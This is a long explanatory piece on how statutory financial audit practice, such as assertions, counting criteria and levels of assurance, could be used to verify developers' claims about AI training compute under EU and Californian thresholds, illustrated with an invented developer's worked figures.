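# Applying Financial Audit Methods to the Verification of AI Training Compute

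## What a compute claim is and what a financial audit does

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. In the European Union and California, a developer takes on extra legal duties once a model's training compute passes a fixed threshold. The developer counts the operations itself, and its written statement of the total is a compute claim. Few people outside the company ever test these claims.

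Companies also do their own counting when they prepare financial statements, but the law requires an independent accountant to examine the statements and report to the people who rely on them. This is called a statutory audit. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) treats this system as the obvious comparison for checking AI, and its *Financial Assurance* (2024) collects proposals for copying parts of it, including a board to oversee AI auditors. The accounting firm PwC told the agency that financial reporting was the "gold standard", but its view should be discounted somewhat because it sells audits.

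### Counting the operations

A chip's speed and the work it has done are separate quantities with similar abbreviations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, the chip's rating in FLOP per second is the car's speed. The remaining quantity is time, which for AI chips is usually measured in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip running, or available to run, for one hour. Many sources say GPU-hour, after the graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip.

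Chips seldom reach their rated peak, because they wait for data, memory and one another. Developers therefore multiply that peak by a utilisation rate, the share of it that the chips achieved.

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 64 million chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the claim works out as:

64,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP

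The legal threshold in this invented case is 10^26 FLOP, and the claim falls about a fifth short of it. At 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, another 15.4 million chip-hours would put the model over. The developer controlled 100,000 such chips over the 90-day period, which is 216 million chip-hours (100,000 × 24 × 90). The claim accounts for 64 million of them, and the remaining 152 million presumably went to other work. If slightly more than a tenth of that remainder went into training this model, the model is over the threshold and the claim is wrong.

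The utilisation rate matters just as much. With the same 64 million chip-hours, the total reaches 10^26 at a utilisation of about 43%, and invoices do not show that rate.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls this the hardware-based approach. It also describes a parameter-based approach, which estimates the total from the model rather than the machines. Parameters are the values inside a model that training adjusts. One check it discusses is whether the two estimates agree.

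### Why laws use training compute

Legislators worry about what a model can do, which nobody can test before the model exists. But a developer has to plan for the chips, so it can estimate the total compute before training starts and know it before release. The total also gives some indication of the result, because researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together, a relationship described by scaling laws.

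Practical abilities improve less smoothly as compute increases. Small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring rather than to the models. The article argues that this scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or it isn't.

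Compute thresholds are also attractive because frontier training takes millions of dollars and specialised chips, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

The main objection is that compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take about 10^25 some two and a half years later. Erben and colleagues add that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers get more out of a model after the main training run, for instance by letting it reason for longer when it answers. They would use thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, while the law-journal article proposes using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Both positions seem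 right, but they concern where the threshold should be set, whereas an auditor takes the threshold as given and checks whether the reported compute is correct.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The first compute threshold in force came with President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The EU's threshold has lasted longer. Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so could pose systemic risk. Since August 2025, its provider has had to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 51(3) provides for updates to the threshold as the technology changes, so an auditor has to look up the figure in force on the date of the claim.

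California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. When *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the law in November, it was in force and the state was still working out how to apply it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

Congress could override all three, and in October 2026 it looked as if it might. Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft would have displaced some state AI laws and seems to have set the federal threshold at 10^25. The evidence for that number is thin. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) takes it from a social media post by the investor David Sacks, who opposed the draft and argued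 that so low a threshold would eventually catch start-ups. He has a point that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, since the compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and at that rate the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 in about eighteen months.

Anthropic then promised a rewrite, but it conceded only the wording on state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. By December the debate had moved to other bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. The July version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, set its threshold at 10^26. The 10^25 threshold is law in Europe but has only been proposed in Washington.

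Another of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency cap the growth of inputs to frontier models, of which compute is the most obvious. A developer would then have more reason to understate its compute, because it would have to stay under a limit, whereas today passing a threshold only brings added duties.

For the invented developer, the choice of threshold determines how much an error in the count matters. Its 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP is eight times the European threshold, and no plausible error would bring it below that threshold. But if the true chip-hours were a quarter higher than counted, the total would exceed 10^26.

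### Who produces the figure

The developer calculates its training compute from its own records, which outsiders usually don't see. Erben and colleagues ran into this problem while writing guidance on how to measure compute. Of the companies then releasing models specialised in reasoning, only the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided up its compute. For the rest of their evidence, they relied on limited data and informal conversations with employees. If specialists working for the Commission's research centre had to rely on such evidence, an ordinary reader has very little with which to check a compute claim.

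Both works on thresholds nevertheless list verifiability as an advantage of compute. Erben and colleagues say third parties such as cloud providers could "potentially" verify usage without seeing proprietary information. Few third parties do this.

SB 53 takes a similar approach. Singer and colleagues describe its design as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify. They also say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and that the choice of which companies the policy should cover is still open. The compute figure largely determines which companies are covered, and the companies themselves supply it. A developer that puts its own compute below the threshold owes no notice under it, so the claims that most need checking are the least likely to reach a regulator. Other kinds of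 outside scrutiny are growing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, but it is unclear whether those auditors will examine compute.

### How a statutory audit works

A financial audit begins with accounts that the company's directors, not the auditor, prepare and take responsibility for. NTIA describes US audits as reviews of claims that management has certified, covering both the figures and the company's internal controls over them. A compute claim fits this form because it is a number that the developer can certify with a signature.

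An audit also needs criteria, the written rules that define a correct figure. An auditor can't check a profit figure, for example, until someone has decided when a sale counts as a sale. In the US, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body, writes these rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, recognises them as "generally accepted". The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron collapse, sets separate rules for how auditors should do their work. Training compute has no agreed measurement standard equivalent to the accounting rules, and practice differs even on whether the total should include work after the main training run.

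The auditor then plans by risk. Checking every transaction in a large company would cost more than it is worth, so the auditor concentrates on the areas where a serious misstatement (a gap between what the company reports and what the criteria require) is most likely. The auditor might spend an hour on head office rent and much longer on revenue that arrived in the last week of the year from an unknown customer. In the compute case, the chip's peak speed is on a data sheet and needs little work, while the utilisation rate and the unclaimed 152 million chip-hours need a lot.

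Most of an auditor's work is gathering evidence. Auditors inspect contracts and invoices, recalculate totals, count stock, sample transactions and write to banks and customers for direct confirmation. They generally give more weight to evidence from outside the company than to evidence from inside it, provided it really comes from outside. At the German payments company Wirecard, evidence that appeared to come from outside did not.

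At the end, the auditor gives a written opinion on whether the statement meets the criteria. The opinion is for third parties such as shareholders, lenders and regulators, who cannot inspect the company themselves. It does not cover whether the business is well run or the shares are cheap. An opinion on a compute claim would be just as narrow, covering whether the number given to a regulator was right under the counting rules and leaving the model's safety for others to assess. NTIA judges the American financial audit system relatively effective, while noting that both the standards and the oversight board have critics.

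### The properties an auditor tests

Auditors check separate properties of a number, because "Is this number right?" is too vague a question to plan work around. They call these properties assertions, since management implicitly asserts each one when it signs the accounts. Five matter most for a total that builds up over a period, such as revenue or training compute.

| Property | Meaning | How a compute claim could fail |
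|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The recorded activity took place | The log shows chip-hours for days when the cluster was down |
| Completeness | The figure includes everything that belongs in it | The developer rented extra chips from a cloud provider for part of the training and left them out |
| Accuracy | The amounts and the arithmetic are correct | The chips averaged 45% utilisation, not 35%, which puts the total at about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP |
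| Cut-off | Entries fall in the right period | Training ran on for ten days after the 90-day period, and the count stopped at day 90 |
| Classification | Entries sit under the right heading | The log labels a training job as inference, the running of a finished model for users |

Each assertion calls for different work. An auditor tests accuracy by recalculating, and tests cut-off by looking closely at the days on either side of the closing date. Erben and colleagues, writing about AI policy, make a similar division between verifying a declared amount and verifying that a developer has no undeclared training runs. The first mostly involves occurrence and accuracy, while the second involves completeness and is much harder.

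### Which way the figure is likely to be wrong

Financial auditors worry mostly about overstated assets and income, and much of their routine is designed to catch them. Managers' pay and the share price tend to rise with profit, and lenders want to see assets, so companies are tempted to report sales that never happened or inventory that doesn't exist. Auditors also have procedures for understatement, since companies sometimes hide debts, and a firm in a tax dispute may prefer to report a small profit.

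A developer has the opposite temptation, to understate its compute, but mainly when it is near a threshold, whereas the incentive to misstate profit is spread more evenly. Under a 10^26 FLOP rule, a developer at 3 × 10^25 gains nothing by reporting 2 × 10^25. One at 1.05 × 10^26 can escape every duty the threshold triggers by reporting 5% less, and it may be able to do so without lying, by settling each doubtful item in its own favour. Some developers will instead be tempted to overstate their compute, since a large training run impresses investors and customers, so an auditor should ask who uses the figure, and for what, before assuming which way it is likely to be misstated.

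Auditors test for overstatement and understatement differently. To catch an overstatement, an auditor starts from the records and checks that the recorded items exist. To catch an understatement, the auditor has to start from the chips, power bills and cloud contracts and check that each appears in the records, because a sample of entries cannot reveal one that was never made. The auditor of the invented developer could therefore confirm that all 64 million recorded chip-hours were genuine and still not know whether the model had passed 10^26.

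## Fixing the claim and the counting rules

Before testing any chip-hours, an auditor needs to know exactly what the developer is claiming and which rules its count follows. Suppose the invented developer had also used 20 million chip-hours on a training run it later abandoned. Its total is 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP if abandoned runs don't count and about 1.06 × 10^26 if they do. More evidence about the chips won't show which total to use, because what the chips did is not in dispute.

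ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, allows an auditor to take on work only if suitable criteria exist. An auditor who finds the criteria missing or unsuitable must raise this with the client and, if the client can't fix the problem, turn the engagement down unless the law requires them to accept it. An opinion that a figure is correct under rules nobody has fixed would mislead its readers, though a regulator who would prefer some checking to none may find this requirement pedantic.

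The standard sets five tests for whether criteria are suitable. Criteria are relevant if the resulting figure helps its readers make a decision, and complete if they leave out nothing that could change that decision. They are reliable if different people who apply them to the same facts reach reasonably consistent results. They are neutral if they are free from bias, which rules out a definition shaped to keep a particular model below the threshold. They are understandable if readers can tell what the figure covers.

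A developer may write its own criteria, as long as they pass these tests and readers can see them. If the criteria come from legislation, or from a recognised body that followed an open process, the auditor can presume they are suitable unless something suggests otherwise.

### Counting from the hardware

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two ways to count. The hardware-based formula is

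C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second and U their average utilisation. The invented developer's 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP follows this formula, with its 64 million chip-hours as the product N × L.

That product could come from about 29,600 chips running for all 90 days, or from all 100,000 running for just under 27 days. The second case would leave different evidence, because no other work could have run on the cluster for almost four weeks, and customers or researchers would have noticed. An auditor should therefore ask for N and L separately. When the number of chips changes during training, the Commission has developers apply the formula to each period and add up the results.

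Average rates should also be weighted by chip-hours. If 48 million of the chip-hours ran at 40% and 16 million at 20%, the correct average is 35%, because three times as many chip-hours ran at the higher rate. A developer that averaged the two rates without weighting them would get 30% and report 6.9 × 10^25.

In its worked examples, the Commission assumed 50% utilisation for two small models whose developers had published only chip-hours and chip types. The same assumption would put the hypothetical developer at 1.15 × 10^26, over the threshold, so the result depends heavily on U. A 50% assumption is reasonable for a rough estimate of someone else's model, but an auditor testing a claim this close to the threshold needs a measured rate.

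H, the chip's peak speed, depends on numerical precision. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and the Commission wants all operations counted equally, whatever their precision. On older Nvidia chips the 8-bit peak is usually twice the 16-bit peak, and on the newer Rubin chips it is 4.4 times as high, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread. If the invented developer's 10^15 is a 16-bit rating but the developer trained in 8-bit at twice the speed, then 64 million chip-hours at 35% come to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission doesn't specify which peak to use, so the written claim has to state it.

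### Counting from the architecture

The other method ignores the chips and works out how many operations the model's design requires. Training consists of forward passes, in which the model makes predictions, and backward passes, which work out how to adjust its parameters. The total is the number of full passes multiplied by the operations in each. For many large language models the Commission accepts a shortcut:

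C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The invented developer's total would be consistent with a model that has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens.

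D means tokens processed, including repeats. Another of the Commission's examples has a dataset of 61 billion tokens, but its developer went through it 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. An auditor who used the dataset size from a data invoice as D would understate the compute by a factor of 164. The shortcut also assumes a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those P has to be the number used per token.

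Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both counts. This would also help an auditor, because the hardware count comes from the operations team's logs and the architecture count from the researchers' design files, so someone falsifying one would have to adjust the other to match. But the counts can differ without falsification, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. A utilisation rate based on everything the chips executed includes that repeated work, while the architecture count leaves it out. The Commission lets developers exclude it, so a developer using the hardware method can subtract it, and an auditor would want to see the subtraction.

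### Four sets of counting rules

The formulas can't tell a developer which chip-hours to put into them. Four sets of rules now offer an answer.

The Commission's general rule is that developers should account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions that the Commission may change. Erben and colleagues propose an "inclusionary-by-default" rule, which counts everything that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model and then allows specific exclusions under clear criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidance in 2024. According to a critical summary in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), the guidance recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues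 offer seven principles of their own. The first is to count everything the developer spends on the project, which is the broadest of the four rules.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues (default rule) | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned training runs | Out, if only the staff learned from them | Out, since they update no deployed model | Out | In |
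| Making synthetic data | In, unless the data is public | Not settled by the default | Apparently out | In |
| Reinforcement learning | In, except for training reward models | In | Depends on the meaning of "end-to-end" | In |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Out | Not settled by the default | Apparently out | In, unless it is someone else's open model |

Casper and colleagues argue that abandoned runs should count. They point out that developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best, and they argue that ignoring the others invites companies to move work into whatever category is exempt. They are probably right, but their rule is harder to audit because someone has to decide where a project begins. They concede that basic research that later feeds into a model is a grey area.

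Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. The Commission counts the computation used to generate it, including rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. But the Commission exempts failed synthetic-data experiments if the developer discards the results. The difference between a rejected batch and a failed experiment may depend on how an engineer described the job, so an auditor would have to read the job descriptions closely.

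Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The Commission never names reinforcement learning, but its rule on parameter updates plainly covers the learning, and its general rule seems to cover the attempts. The Commission excludes the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the work after the main run, to improve the model's reasoning. If the invented developer had left out a fifth of its true total by not counting such work, that total would be 80 million chip-hours, or 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP.

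Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but appears to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, as synthetic data. Casper and colleagues want the teacher's training included in the total. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs under $6 million without counting R1, which had served as a teacher. An auditor who included R1 would have to avoid counting the same work twice, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model.

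They also differ on safety work. To avoid discouraging developers from fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, Casper and colleagues would exempt that work if the developer can justify the exemption in writing. The Commission exempts safety testing but not this kind of fine-tuning, which updates the model's parameters.

Of the four, the Commission's annex comes closest to usable criteria. It followed a month of public consultation and deals with specific cases that a developer and an auditor would otherwise argue about. But the Commission says the guidelines are not binding and concern only the AI Act, and it accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. California's law, which sets the invented developer's threshold, counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It leaves open how to count distillation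 and synthetic data. The developer would have to write down how it treats both, and a sensible place to do so is the itemised report that Casper and colleagues recommend, which gives a reason for every estimate and exemption.

### Totals, thresholds and splits

Developers make different kinds of claim about compute, and the auditor has to know which one is on the table.

A claim about a model's total training compute, such as 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, can be too high or too low. The auditor needs a definite figure and has to test for both errors.

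A developer can instead claim only that the model's training compute is below 10^26 FLOP. Then only undercounting matters, and the developer needn't publish the total. For a small company the test can be crude, since its chips might not have been capable of 10^26 operations in the period even if they had done nothing else. The invented developer can't use this shortcut, because its 216 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation come to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The claim also needs a date, because under a cumulative rule further training adds to the count, and a claim that is true in March may be false by September.

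The remaining kind of claim is a breakdown of the developer's total compute by use, such as research or serving customers. It gives no direct information about any one model, and until recently it had little place in the debate about thresholds.

### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Lifland wants this as a step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying more capable AI, because a company that promised to limit its research compute would need a way to prove it had done so. He divides verification into two questions, whether the compute the auditors can see is split as the company claims and whether there is other compute they can't see. He considers publishing the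 reports desirable but less essential.

Eight days later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) described the procedure in more detail. The company logs every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it took and details such as the user, chip type, time window, model and data, and whether the output feeds into training. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100. AI and human reviewers then sort the workloads by whether they contribute to AI capabilities, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle because of downtime, spare machines or racks not yet in service.

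Their example split appears below, with the chip-hours it would imply for the invented developer's 216 million.

| Use | Share | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 41 |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 4 |
| Safeguard classifiers, which monitor for misuse | 4% | 9 |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 138 |
| Other research and development | 4% | 9 |
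| Idle | 7% | 15 |

Larsen and Dean describe the 2% as part of the customer share, but the figures add up to 100% only if it is separate. An auditor would ask for a correction before going further, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether customers account for 19% or 21%.

The invented developer's training run of 64 million chip-hours fits within the 138 million for capabilities research, leaving 74 million. If about a fifth of those went into the same model, the model would be over the threshold, and the split would be just as accurate. To test a claim about one model, an auditor would need the underlying log, where each entry is labeled with the model it served.

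The categories also don't match the rules for counting a total. Larsen and Dean file the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning under internal inference, while a developer following the Commission's general rule would probably count them as training compute. So an auditor can't get the total just by adding up the entries labelled "training". Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can hide large capability gains in another category. That may be good enough for a policy proposal, and they say they aren't very confident in any given detail. But such a loose definition would fail the reliability test for audit criteria, because two reviewers could sort the same job differently.

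Anthropic has already published a split of its own, estimating that in one week of July 2026 safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Such percentages depend on the total used as the base. In Larsen and Dean's example, the same non-capabilities research is 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to monitor such figures. It would be better for the evaluators, rather than Anthropic, to choose which week is measured.

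### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than the 10^26 threshold, and in many cases considerably fewer.

To check the word "most", an auditor would first need a list of the models released in the year and a rule for deciding whether two versions built on the same base count as one model or two. Nesov, in the thread started by backslashN, guesses that several Opus models fall below the threshold while the larger Mythos and Fable models probably exceed it. If versions share a base, each version's total should include the compute used to train that base, at least under the Commission's rules.

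The auditor would then need the counting rules. backslashN reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This helps, but the claim itself should include it. Distillation could matter more. Nesov speculates that one of the Opus models learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If he is right, the Commission's rules would exclude the larger model's training compute from the Opus total, while Casper and colleagues would include it, which might push the total above 10^26.

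Nesov had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of the Opus 4 models. To fit Kaplan's statement, he changed his assumptions about the number format, utilisation rate and tokens per parameter, and roughly halved his hardware estimate. An outsider who can adjust three loose assumptions can match almost any figure the company gives, so this kind of agreement is weak evidence that the statement is true.

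An auditor could determine those numbers from Anthropic's records without calculating a precise total for every model. An upper bound would be enough for any model that used far less than 10^26. The auditor would focus on models close to that threshold. The narrower the majority that "most" refers to, the more of those models would need a firm answer.

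## Choosing reasonable or limited assurance

Once the parties have settled the claim and the counting rules, someone has to decide how much work the auditor will do to check the figure. The invented developer might pay for interviews and a few spot checks, or for an auditor who also tests its systems and writes to its suppliers. International standards define two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, and the level determines what the auditor may write in the final report. A third kind of engagement, agreed-upon procedures, gives no assurance.

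The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose auditing rules many countries adopt, defines both levels of assurance. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the IAASB's general standard that would govern a compute claim, distinguishes them by engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion about a materially misstated figure. A misstatement is material if it could change a reader's decision. For reasonable assurance, the auditor has to reduce engagement risk to an "acceptably low" level. Some risk remains because auditors test only a selection of items and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

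The auditor accepts a greater risk for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance. The work must still be meaningful, which the IAASB defines as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Neither level has a set percentage. Limited assurance can fall anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports may rest on very different amounts of work.

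A newer standard, ISSA 5000, applies the same two levels to sustainability reports, such as a company's statement of its greenhouse gas emissions. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), it takes effect for reporting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, and auditors may apply it earlier. The IAASB gave the same date in September 2026, when it updated its list of countries that have adopted the standard. A developer couldn't use ISSA 5000 for a compute claim by calling compute a sustainability matter, because the guide rules out such labels. The standard is still a useful model because companies calculate emissions, like compute, from activity records and conversion rates, and because the guide compares the two levels in more detail than ISAE 3000 does.

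### What the auditor does at each level

Limited and reasonable assurance differ from the risk assessment onward. Under ISSA 5000, an auditor giving limited assurance assesses the risk of misstatement for each disclosure as a whole, while one giving reasonable assurance assesses it separately for each assertion, such as occurrence or completeness. For limited assurance, the developer's auditor could therefore focus on utilisation as the most likely source of error. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also need to assess the risk that the developer left out chip-hours, counted the wrong days or misclassified training jobs.

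Limited and reasonable assurance also differ in how the auditor treats the developer's internal controls. For example, the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, might require every job to be labeled with the name of the model it serves. Limited assurance requires the auditor only to consider the process that produced the figure, so an engineer's explanation of this rule might be enough. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to evaluate the control's design and check, by more than asking staff, that the developer has put it into practice. An auditor who wants to rely on the labels must also test whether the control worked. That would mean finding out who could edit a label afterwards, and whether anyone did during the 90 days.

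Auditors at both levels use analytical procedures, which compare reported figures with what the auditor would expect. For limited assurance, it may be enough that the figure moves in the right direction or looks plausible. The developer's 64 million chip-hours are about 30% of the 216 million available, a plausible share for a large training run. For reasonable assurance, the expectation has to be precise enough to reveal a material misstatement. The 15.4 million chip-hours that would put the model over the threshold are only 7% of capacity, so a rough comparison with capacity would miss them.

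The table shows what the work might involve for each part of the claim. The agreed-upon procedures in the last column are only examples, since the parties choose them.

| Part of the claim | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second | Inspect chips and purchase records, and check the number format in the training code | Read the data sheet and ask which number format the run used | Record the model numbers of 100 chips |
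| 64 million chip-hours | Sample jobs from the log and trace them to machine records | Compare monthly totals with capacity and look at a few large jobs | Trace the 50 largest jobs and list every mismatch |
| 35% utilisation | Test the measuring software and recalculate the average from raw readings | Ask how engineers measured it and compare it with other runs | Recalculate the average from a file the developer supplies |
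| The other 152 million chip-hours | Sample jobs outside the training label and establish what they did | Ask for a breakdown and follow up anything odd | Search job names for agreed terms and count the hits |
| Rented chips | Ask cloud providers to confirm usage directly | Ask staff and read the list of contracts | Compare named contracts with the log |

An auditor giving limited assurance can't ignore a problem that turns up. Suppose an engineer mentions in passing that the run restarted twice on chips borrowed from another team. If that leads the auditor to believe the total may be materially wrong, ISAE 3000 requires further work until the auditor can conclude either that the total probably isn't materially wrong or that it is. The guide to ISSA 5000 calls this a "deep dive". But an auditor giving limited assurance asks fewer questions, and so is less likely to hear the remark that would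 prompt this work.

The developer also can't easily switch levels once the work has begun. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may not agree to change the terms without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. If the auditor found a gap in the developer's logs, the developer could not avoid the problem by asking for limited assurance instead.

### The wording of each conclusion

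A reasonable assurance report states an opinion in positive form. For the invented developer, it might read: "In our opinion, the reported 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP complies, in all material respects, with the stated counting rules."

IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes model limited assurance conclusions, in which the auditor writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the information is wrong. The auditor must add that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been. The auditor must also summarise the work, because the conclusion means little to a reader who doesn't know how thoroughly the auditor checked.

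If the model's true total later turned out to be 1.1 × 10^26, the reasonable assurance opinion would have been wrong, but the limited assurance conclusion would still be literally true, because the auditor had noticed nothing. A regulator that wants to know whether a model is over the threshold therefore gets a direct answer only from a reasonable assurance opinion.

### Agreed-upon procedures

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor and the client agree on a list of checks, and the auditor carries them out and reports the results. IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) calls these results findings and requires them to be objectively verifiable. For example, the auditor may report that 47 of the 50 largest jobs matched machine records but may not conclude that the log is reliable, so readers have to decide for themselves what the three mismatches mean.

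The client also takes responsibility for the choice of checks by acknowledging that they suit the purpose. If the client is the developer, it could choose checks it expects to pass. The auditor must refuse if the checks are plainly inappropriate, but a list can be unhelpful without being plainly inappropriate. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AT Section 201* handles this better in one respect, because the parties for whom the auditor does the work agree on the checks and are responsible for whether they are sufficient. A state agency could be one of those parties and insist on a search of the 152 million unclaimed chip-hours. It would then need staff who know what to ask for and how to interpret the answers.

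One advantage of this kind of engagement is that the auditor gives no view on total compute, so nobody has to decide first whether compute used for synthetic data or distillation counts towards it. The auditor can report the chip-hours in each category and leave the legal question to the agency.

### Whether readers can tell the levels apart

This careful wording is useful only if readers understand it. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) acknowledges that investors used to audited accounts may expect the same confidence from sustainability information. Several experiments have tested how readers respond, mostly using business students in place of ordinary investors.

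In the most informative study, *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) recruited 117 MBA students and 110 auditors with nearly nine years' experience on average. Each participant read an invented company's statement about its water use, with a report giving either limited or reasonable assurance, and rated their trust in the statement on 11-point scales. The students trusted the statement less with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance (p = 0.003, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). But with limited assurance, they still trusted it more than the auditors did (p = 0.040). With reasonable assurance, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

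The evidence for that mismatch is moderate. The key test, of whether the gap between the groups depended on the assurance level, only just passed the usual cut-off, with p = 0.042 on a lenient one-tailed test. The study also treats the auditors' confidence as correct, though auditors could be too pessimistic about limited assurance. On the other hand, the study probably understates how much readers miss, because participants had to identify the level they had read about and try again if they got it wrong, a check that readers of real reports don't get.

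An Egyptian experiment suggests how much that correction matters. In *Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026), 87 postgraduate business students read explanations of the two levels and then assurance reports on an invented renewable energy company. The researchers excluded 39 of them, or 45%, for failing to identify which level a report gave. The remaining 48 preferred reasonable assurance. Among those who saw an audit firm's reports, average willingness to rely on the information rose from about 6.0 with limited assurance to 7.6 with reasonable. This preference is less useful to a regulator than the number of exclusions, because everyone saw the limited report first and could easily guess that the second was meant to be better.

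The same students reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance from a firm outside the audit profession than to limited assurance from an audit firm. If that holds for compute, an engineering company that understood chips could do the work without losing readers' trust.

Not every experiment finds that investors respond better to more assurance. Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, tested 436 US investors, varying the level of assurance and whether the sustainability assurance report was separate from the one on the accounts. In a conference paper with a similar design, *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, the level mattered only when the report was separate, and then participants made higher investment judgments with limited assurance. Readers may have misread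 the wording, since it is hard to see why else weaker checking would make a company more attractive. A compute report should at least be a separate document and state the level of assurance in plain words near the top.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

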